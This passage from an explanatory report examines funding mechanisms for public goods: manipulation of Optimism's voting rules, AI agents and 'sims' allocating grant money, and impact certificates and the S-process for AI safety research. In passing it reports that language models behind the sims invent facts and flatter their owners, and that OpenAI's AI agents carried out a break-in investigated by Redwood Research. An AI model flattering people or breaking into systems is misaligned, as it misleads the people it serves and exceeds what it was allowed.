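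The Round 2 rule still did best of the four, meeting five of the seven standards. The Round 3 rule met none, and under it, extra support for a project could reduce its payment. Median rules can also be unfair to minorities. If two voters give everything to X and a third gives everything to Y, a plain median gives Y nothing, while the mean gives it a third of the money.

Briman and colleagues recommended a different median rule, called "majoritarian phantom". Ordinary medians seldom add up to the whole budget, so somebody has to rescale them, and voters can exploit the rescaling. The majoritarian phantom rule adds made-up votes to the real ones for each project and adjusts the made-up ones until the medians add up to the whole budget. It is strategyproof if voters want the result to be as close as possible to their own ballot.

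They compared the rules on artificial ballots and on a simplified version of the Round 4 data, in which 108 badgeholders divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects. The new rule was the hardest to manipulate by bribing or removing voters, and it gave a single voter the least power to change the result. Its other advantages were often small and not statistically significant. It came third, behind the Round 1 and Round 2 rules, at recovering the "ground truth", a set of preferences the simulation had mixed into every ballot. This tests whether a rule can find an opinion that voters share, but that opinion could be wrong about which projects were useful.

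Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead recommended quadratic voting in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, research partly funded by the Optimism Foundation. They looked at ways to exploit each rule. Under a median that ignores blank votes, as in Round 3, opponents can hurt a project by giving it almost nothing. If three badgeholders give it 20, 50 and 60 votes, the median is 50. If two opponents then give it one vote each, the median falls to 20. Leaving their votes blank would not have changed the median.

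Voters can gain influence under quadratic voting by trading votes. Suppose two voters with 100 votes each support different projects. If each gives all their votes to their favourite, each project scores √100, or 10. If both split their votes equally between the two projects, each project scores 2 × √50, or about 14, which gives both voters 41% more influence. Each must trust the other to keep the bargain, so Yu and colleagues suggested changing the voters regularly to give them less chance to build trust.

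They then simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. Their manipulation score measures how much an attack changes the payments, and zero means no change. When projects colluded, quadratic voting scored about 0.25, while the mean and median rules scored over 9,000. That is roughly the score that would result if four projects took the entire budget.

These figures greatly overstate the difference between the rules. In the published equations for this attack, voters outside the colluding group give almost nothing to any project under the mean and median rules, but keep their honest ballots under quadratic voting. In a real round with mean voting, 10 colluders out of 133 would control about 7.5% of the votes, so they could not capture nearly all the money. The phantom votes and the bargain between two voters are sound examples of manipulation, but the simulation is poor evidence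 that quadratic voting is thousands of times safer.

The two studies also tested different kinds of cheating. A strategyproof rule protects against one dishonest voter but not necessarily against a group, so Optimism could not choose between the recommendations without knowing which kind is more common. Neither study measured how much manipulation took place in the real rounds, or whether the projects that received more money did more good.

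### From voting on projects to voting on measures

Even honest badgeholders had trouble judging impact. According to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, the 24 badgeholders in Round 1 could not tell how much more useful one project was than another, and by Round 3 the number of projects was overwhelming. Dao wrote that many badgeholders stopped checking applications and chose names they recognised from conferences or social media. A better formula for counting votes can't fix this, because the ballots lack the information about impact.

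Optimism began experimenting with having badgeholders vote on measures of impact, which a program could then apply to every project. Dao described the seventh round as part of this move towards automatic measurement and criticised Optimism's use of gas fees, which users pay for transactions, as its main measure. A project can raise its score by generating transactions that are useful to no one, and maintenance work that generates none gets no credit. Choosing measures takes less time than reading hundreds of applications, but it concentrates the argument about values in a few choices that most applicants never see. It is unclear how much Optimism has paid out in 2026.

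### AI agents as allocators

Gitcoin has tested whether software can predict what people will fund. During GG23, data scientists had 36 hours to build models that forecast how $1.5 million would be divided among projects. The best of the 11 entries had an error score of 0.016 when compared with the actual outcome, while random guessing scored about 0.04, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. But a model that predicts donations well will also reproduce the donors' mistakes, including a preference for famous projects.

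Deep Funding, a method that Buterin has promoted, asks experts instead of donors to compare pairs of software projects and judge how much more credit one deserves than the other. A machine-learning model then extends their judgements to a network with more than 40,000 links. Dao, who took part, reported that after a year the organisers had only about 600 data points, and that one person had judged 64.5% of the comparisons. Dao estimated a margin of error of around 11 percentage points and argued that the data were too sparse to show which model was best. Dao has since helped develop a competing approach, but the small number of comparisons is a serious problem regardless.

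DeepGov, an experiment based on Deep Funding, gave the public a choice of AI "politicians" during GG23. Its organisers first surveyed Gitcoin's community about what deserved money. *DeepGov* reports that participants broadly agreed that funding should favour projects that help the most people, but disagreed about whether cost-effectiveness should be the main criterion. The organisers used the answers to write principles for three AI agents: Panda, which favoured the environment and care; Luna, an "open source capitalist" which favoured efficiency; and Grant, a "Gitcoin communist" which favoured equity. Each agent read every open-source application and proposed a way to divide the money.

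Gitcoin's users could then elect one agent to control $25,000. Voters needed a Passport score above 15. According to *GG23 DeepGov*, each received 100 credits, plus five for every dollar they had previously donated through Gitcoin, and the organisers planned to use quadratic voting. Under the usual square-root rule, someone who had donated $1,000 would have 5,100 credits and about 71 votes, while a newcomer would have 10 votes. The organisers extended the deadline from 25 April to 4 May 2025, according to *DeepGov Phase 3*.

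There seems to be no published account of who won, how many people voted or what happened to the $25,000. Even a full result would have shown only which set of values voters preferred, not whether the agents were good at judging projects. Testing that would have required comparing the agents' reviews with those of people who knew the software well.

Some of the people behind DeepGov later built Simocracy, which uses AI stand-ins called "sims". Each sim's owner writes a short statement of values and chooses a speaking style, and a language model follows both when it discusses proposals. The owner is supposed to confirm the decision. In *The Legitimacy Engine*, Dao compared the sim to a clerk who does the reading for a judge, and warned that language models invent facts, flatter their users and oversimplify technical questions.

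Simocracy's *Bhutan AI Residency · 2026* (2026) shows seven sims dividing $5,000 among eight proposals. The trial at Funding the Commons in March 2026 used the same sum. Each sim estimated how valuable further money would be to each proposal, and a program then gave out the budget in small steps, following the S-process. The sims' reasons could be inspected. One sim reduced its support for a $5,000 proposal because the project was aiming for $2 million. Sims could also draft proposals, and one asked for AI subscriptions so that participants in a test could use better tools.

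The Hypercerts Foundation claims that the sims chose much as their owners would have. Asking the owners to divide the $5,000 themselves before they saw their sims' answer would have been a simple test of this. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the sims represented their owners or the underlying language model gave them all similar opinions. The trial also didn't show whether the sims chose better projects than a small human committee could have chosen in an afternoon, a reasonable alternative for only eight proposals.

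At DWeb Camp in July 2026, Simocracy's developers described it as a small experiment they had used at two informal events. They said they did not know how it would work in practice and asked the audience where it might be dangerous.

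## Proposals to fund AI safety and existential-risk research with these mechanisms

AI safety research is harder to judge than the finished software Optimism's voters assessed, because software has users who can be counted, while the value of safety research can remain uncertain long after the work is finished. Several people have nevertheless proposed paying for safety research retroactively, and two small platforms, Impact Markets and Manifund, tried to build markets for charitable work. People who had helped to develop the idea raised the serious objection that investors could profit from research that was likely to do harm. Much more money has gone to safety research through the S-process, which Andrew Critch presented at the first Funding the Commons and which pays mostly in advance.

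### The case for paying afterwards

A published method for making AI safer is a public good, free even to competitors of the company that paid for it.

The value of AI safety research is also hard to predict. Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training, began in 2023 as a planned six-month project with $143,000 from Manifund. In 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a research organisation that had received $160 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

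A few donors have great influence over which projects go ahead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has handled over a billion dollars in grants for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving sustains Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Small grantmakers also lack time to study every proposal. In 2025, the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some of the others because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025).

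The Impact Markets team argued that investors could take over much of this work. If one project in ten succeeds, a retroactive funder has to examine only the successes, while many investors with different contacts search for promising projects. Investors would also have a reason to act early, because those who buy first get a larger share for the same money, whereas donors to non-profits often wait in the hope that somebody else will pay.

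Manifund used Timaeus to show how large the reward might be. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, Manifund's $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of its whole programme of such grants. If Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit, the figure is $3.8 million. Manifund chose this example knowing how well it had turned out. A large grant also reflects what a funder expects from an organisation, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of the good it has done.

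That measurement may never be possible. The town council can see in September what has grown in the garden, but if AI never causes a catastrophe, it will be hard to know which research helped to prevent one.

### A prize pool and a chain of funders

The Hypercerts Foundation used AI safety as an example in its whitepaper, with funders and researchers sharing the goal of preventing existential risks from AI. It also suggested that hypercerts for AI safety could have extra fields suited to the subject.

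*Funding for Impact, Not Intention*, by the hypercerts team, illustrates how a hypothetical donor might start by setting aside $2 million for AI safety and limiting the competition to, say, research teams and non-profits that have produced a paper or open-source software. Applicants create hypercerts for finished work, independent evaluators assess them, and the donor buys shares in the best. The team suggests spending 5% to 10% of the pool on evaluation, or $100,000 to $200,000. With 50 applicants, that is $2,000 to $4,000 each, enough for an expert to read a paper closely but probably not to establish what effect the paper had.

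Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of Impact Markets, considered payments over much longer periods. Funders could pay if humanity survived another year, survived the arrival of AGI, or lived with AGI for a year. Few investors would wait that long, so Drescher suggested a chain of funders, each willing to wait longer than the one before. In *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, Drescher argued that investors and retroactive funders differ only in how altruistic they are.

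Suppose a final funder promises $1 million in 2040 for research that turns out to have mattered. In 2030, a patient funder who sees an even chance of that payment, and who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, would pay about $307,000 for the certificate. In 2028, an investor who sees an even chance of selling to that funder would pay the researchers about $139,000 for it, 12 years before the final payment.

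The survival condition gives a selfish investor no special reason to support research that prevents extinction, because every other investment would also become worthless if humanity died out. It also doesn't distinguish useful research from useless research, since both meet the condition if humanity survives, so somebody still has to judge what each project contributed.

### A certificate cannot fall below zero

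A writer called Ofer and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had given a talk on impact certificates at the first Funding the Commons, raised the main objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They pointed out that a certificate for a disastrous project is worth nothing, the same as one for a project that had no effect. Investors therefore share in the gains when a risky project goes well but pay nothing towards the harm when it goes badly.

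The table compares two projects that each have a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good. A retroactive funder would pay the full $1 million for each success. The second project causes $5 million of harm if it fails.

| Project | Result if it succeeds (10%) | Result if it fails (90%) | Average value to society | Price of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless gamble | $1 million of good | Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
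| Harmful gamble | $1 million of good | $5 million of harm | −$4.4 million | $100,000 |

A careful grantmaker would reject the second project. An investor who cares only about money would pay the same for both, even knowing that the second does great harm on average. Short selling (betting that a price will fall) does not help, because $100,000 is the correct price for what the certificate's owner will receive, and anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average.

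This matters a great deal in AI safety because well-meant projects can do lasting damage. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's examples include dangerous machine-learning experiments, publicity that backfires, and work that speeds up AI development or intensifies competition between laboratories.

Ordinary grants have a related weakness, since a harmful project can get funded if just one donor misjudges it. But that donor must at least believe the project will do good, while a market can finance a project even if nobody believes that. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore thought, with some uncertainty, that launching impact markets at the time would do more harm than good, though they saw great potential in the idea if someone could solve this problem.

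They also noticed that the founders of an impact market would face the same temptation. If the market succeeded, the founders could sell certificates for having created it, but if it caused a disaster, they would owe nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt wanted all such work funded in advance.

### Could a market prevent harmful gambles?

Some people who replied to the post thought it held impact markets to an unfair standard, since company shares cannot fall below zero either, and investors in ordinary start-ups also profit from risks that fall partly on other people. One answer was that a start-up usually grows if its product works and stops if it doesn't, and that people it harms can sue. A dangerous research result may do permanent damage after a single publication. The comparison with start-ups is therefore reasonable for a training course that can be improved or closed, but much weaker for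 research that nobody can take back.

The Impact Markets team proposed that retroactive funders pay no more than a project's expected value before it began. The harmful gamble had a negative expected value at the start, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded. But a strict cap also leaves good gambles underfunded. The harmless project in the table had an expected value of $100,000 at the start. If a funder pays at most $100,000 when it succeeds, and success has a 10% chance, an investor will pay only $10,000 for the certificate.

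A pass-or-fail test would work better, with funders refusing any project that looked harmful at the start and paying the others in full. The team's simplest wording, that an action must look morally good and "non-risky" beforehand, comes close to this. But funders would have to apply the test after learning that the project had succeeded, when hindsight makes almost any risk look more sensible than it was. Every funder would also have to apply it, because a certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer, so a single careless funder can make a harmful project profitable.

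Curation was easier to enforce because the team ran its marketplace on its own server, where it could delete any certificate or shut down the site. It also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to vet submissions. Drescher wanted to focus on papers, articles and books, and thought outreach and new organisations were a poor fit. The team argued that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already reward dangerous work, so a carefully run market would add little risk.

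Ofer replied that there was no large retroactive funding for existential-risk work and that a successful market could inspire less careful imitators. Curators would also have to judge every project's risks in advance, which is much of the work that investors were supposed to take over.

Another commenter suggested collateral, a deposit that participants lose if a funder decides that their project did harm. For the harmful gamble, the expected loss on a deposit of about $111,000 is 90% of it, or $100,000. That cancels the expected payment, so the gamble makes no expected profit even if the project itself costs nothing, but the deposit doesn't cover the $5 million of harm.

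The deposit has to be much larger when disaster is unlikely. Consider a project with a 99% chance of earning $1 million and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. On average it does about $1 million of good and $10 million of harm. Removing the expected profit would take a $99 million deposit, which hardly any research group could raise. This is the more worrying case for AI safety, where a project may seem likely to help but still carry a small risk of catastrophe.

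Insurance could cover larger sums. The seller of a certificate would have to hold a policy that paid for all the harm, which a trusted board would assess afterwards. In one commenter's example, Bob's project has an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. A fair premium would cover the expected harm of one death, but Bob could expect payment for only half a life saved. He would lose money on average, so he wouldn't start the project.

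But Bob has to buy the policy before he starts, when he may not plan to sell a certificate. Insurers would also have little experience to price a rare catastrophe from, and no insurer could pay for human extinction. Collateral and insurance could discourage projects with limited and measurable harms, but they don't work for the dangers that most concern people in this field.

The Hypercerts Foundation accepted the objection. Its whitepaper advises against retroactive funding wherever "a significant negative impact is possible", because an open system without government powers cannot punish people after they cause harm. If funders follow this advice, they would have to exclude much of AI safety. Literature reviews, teaching materials and tools for checking published results would probably qualify, but experiments with dangerous AI capabilities and political campaigns that might backfire would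 not. Many technical papers are harder to classify, because a better understanding of AI systems can help people build more powerful ones.

The $2 million prize pool had no such test. Its suggested conditions concerned who did the work and what form the result took. A surprise prize for old work could not have encouraged anyone to take risks, but the hypercerts team wanted the prize to signal what the donor would value in future, which could encourage harmful gambles as well as good work.

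### What happened in the trials

Impact Markets opened in 2022 as a small experiment with a prize contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. The team spent about two years looking for funders. Some people with grant budgets were interested, but the team could find no retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. The project later became GiveWiki.

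Manifund grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets. In 2022 the Future Fund gave its parent charity $500,000 to let Manifold's users donate their winnings. The founders then set up Manifund to create impact markets and built the first version of its website in less than two weeks. In its first round, for Astral Codex Ten, investors backed 18 forecasting projects.

After investors paid, Manifund had nothing to do for six months but wait for results. During that time it began regranting, in which selected people receive budgets and make grants on their own judgement. Regranting and an open platform for grant applications became its main business.

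Manifund organised another certificate round for Astral Codex Ten's 2024 grants. Four charitable funders expressed interest in buying results, according to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*. Investors could not keep their profits. If someone put $100 into a project and it won a prize worth twice its original valuation, they could give $200 to charity. This rule reduces the temptation to finance harmful work for personal gain, but it also excludes most of the world's investors, who want to make money. It is unclear how much the four funders eventually paid.

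Neither round was devoted to AI safety. For the 2024 round, Manifold Markets particularly sought donors interested in biology, social science and forecasting in its *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*. However, Manifund has listed at least one AI safety request for mostly retroactive payment, for earlier work on how to communicate about the subject.

In 2026 Manifund published an assessment titled *What happened to impact markets?* Its author had proposed a session on impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Critch were among the speakers, and nobody signed up. The plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out" because few people have good judgement about early projects and small rounds take too much organising. Manifund still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate large-scale giving, and hopes that AI will make unusual assets cheaper to value.

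For now it recommends that founders set up companies instead of charities. Small funders could buy shares in a safety company, and a large funder could later award it a prize or invest at a higher price, letting the early backers sell. Company law already settles who owns what, so nobody would need a new kind of certificate. This solves the accounting problem, but Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's objection still largely applies, because shareholders can lose only what they paid. It also doesn't help the many safety organisations that are already charities.

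A promise to pay years from now also depends on the donor still having the money, as the collapse of FTX showed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI, and asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. Investors in safety certificates would have to consider the same question.

### The S-process

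The S-process replaces the market with a group of advisers, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls recommenders. Like the sims in San Francisco, they estimate how valuable further money would be to each applicant. A program then divides the money into small amounts and gives each one to the applicant with the highest estimate at that point. An applicant's estimate falls as it receives more money.

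Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to divide. The first dollar to project X scores 10, and the score falls by 1 for every $10,000 X receives. The first dollar to project Y scores 6, and the score falls by 1 for every $20,000 Y receives. The first $40,000 goes to X, which brings its score down to 6. The program then divides the rest so that the scores stay equal. X ends with $60,000 and Y with $40,000, at which point another dollar to either would score 4.

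The donor rates the recommenders in the same way, according to how much the donor trusts each of them with more money. Everyone can see what the current figures would produce, discuss them and change their minds. According to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), the fund found in its 2021 rounds that this method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

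The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how widely recommenders can differ. Those on the track concerned with freedom awarded $1.561 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of very powerful AI, while those on the main track awarded it $46,000. In all, 12 recommenders awarded $34.33 million, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The largest listed award was about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI.

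The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announced rounds from 2019 to 2025 total about $146 million, including $9.62 million organised by a partner, Lightspeed Grants. The fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in 2026, some of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

The growing number of applications is now straining the method. An evaluator who had taken part four times wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had over 200 applications and that the process was "clearly breaking down". Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, which leaves at most nine minutes per application. This evaluator often spent far longer but still thought the process was worthwhile.

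Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, uses a version of the S-process in which evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. It also divides a project's cost among donors in proportion to the total each is giving away, so they have less reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million in total and wants a project to have $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

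In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave the same amount, and Moskovitz about $5 million. Their offers made up roughly three-fifths of the tentative total, so the new platform had so far done little to spread decisions among more donors. The platform had decided its first grants by November 2026, according to *Lightcone Commons*.

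Both schemes include a small retroactive element. At Lightcone Commons, a trusted person can give a project $10,000 immediately. If the next round awards that project $40,000, $10,000 of that goes back into the person's grant budget and the project gets the other $30,000. If the round awards nothing, the budget stays $10,000 smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has similar Speculation Grants, which had already delivered $6.15 million of the money recommended in 2025.

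These early grants reach projects quickly, and nobody personally profits from a lucky gamble. But the next round may come only three months later, too soon to know what most research has achieved. The early giver mainly predicts what other evaluators will like, and funding a harmful project reduces that person's budget no more than funding a useless one. Lightcone Commons also has no veto, so a single donor can fund something that every other donor considers dangerous.
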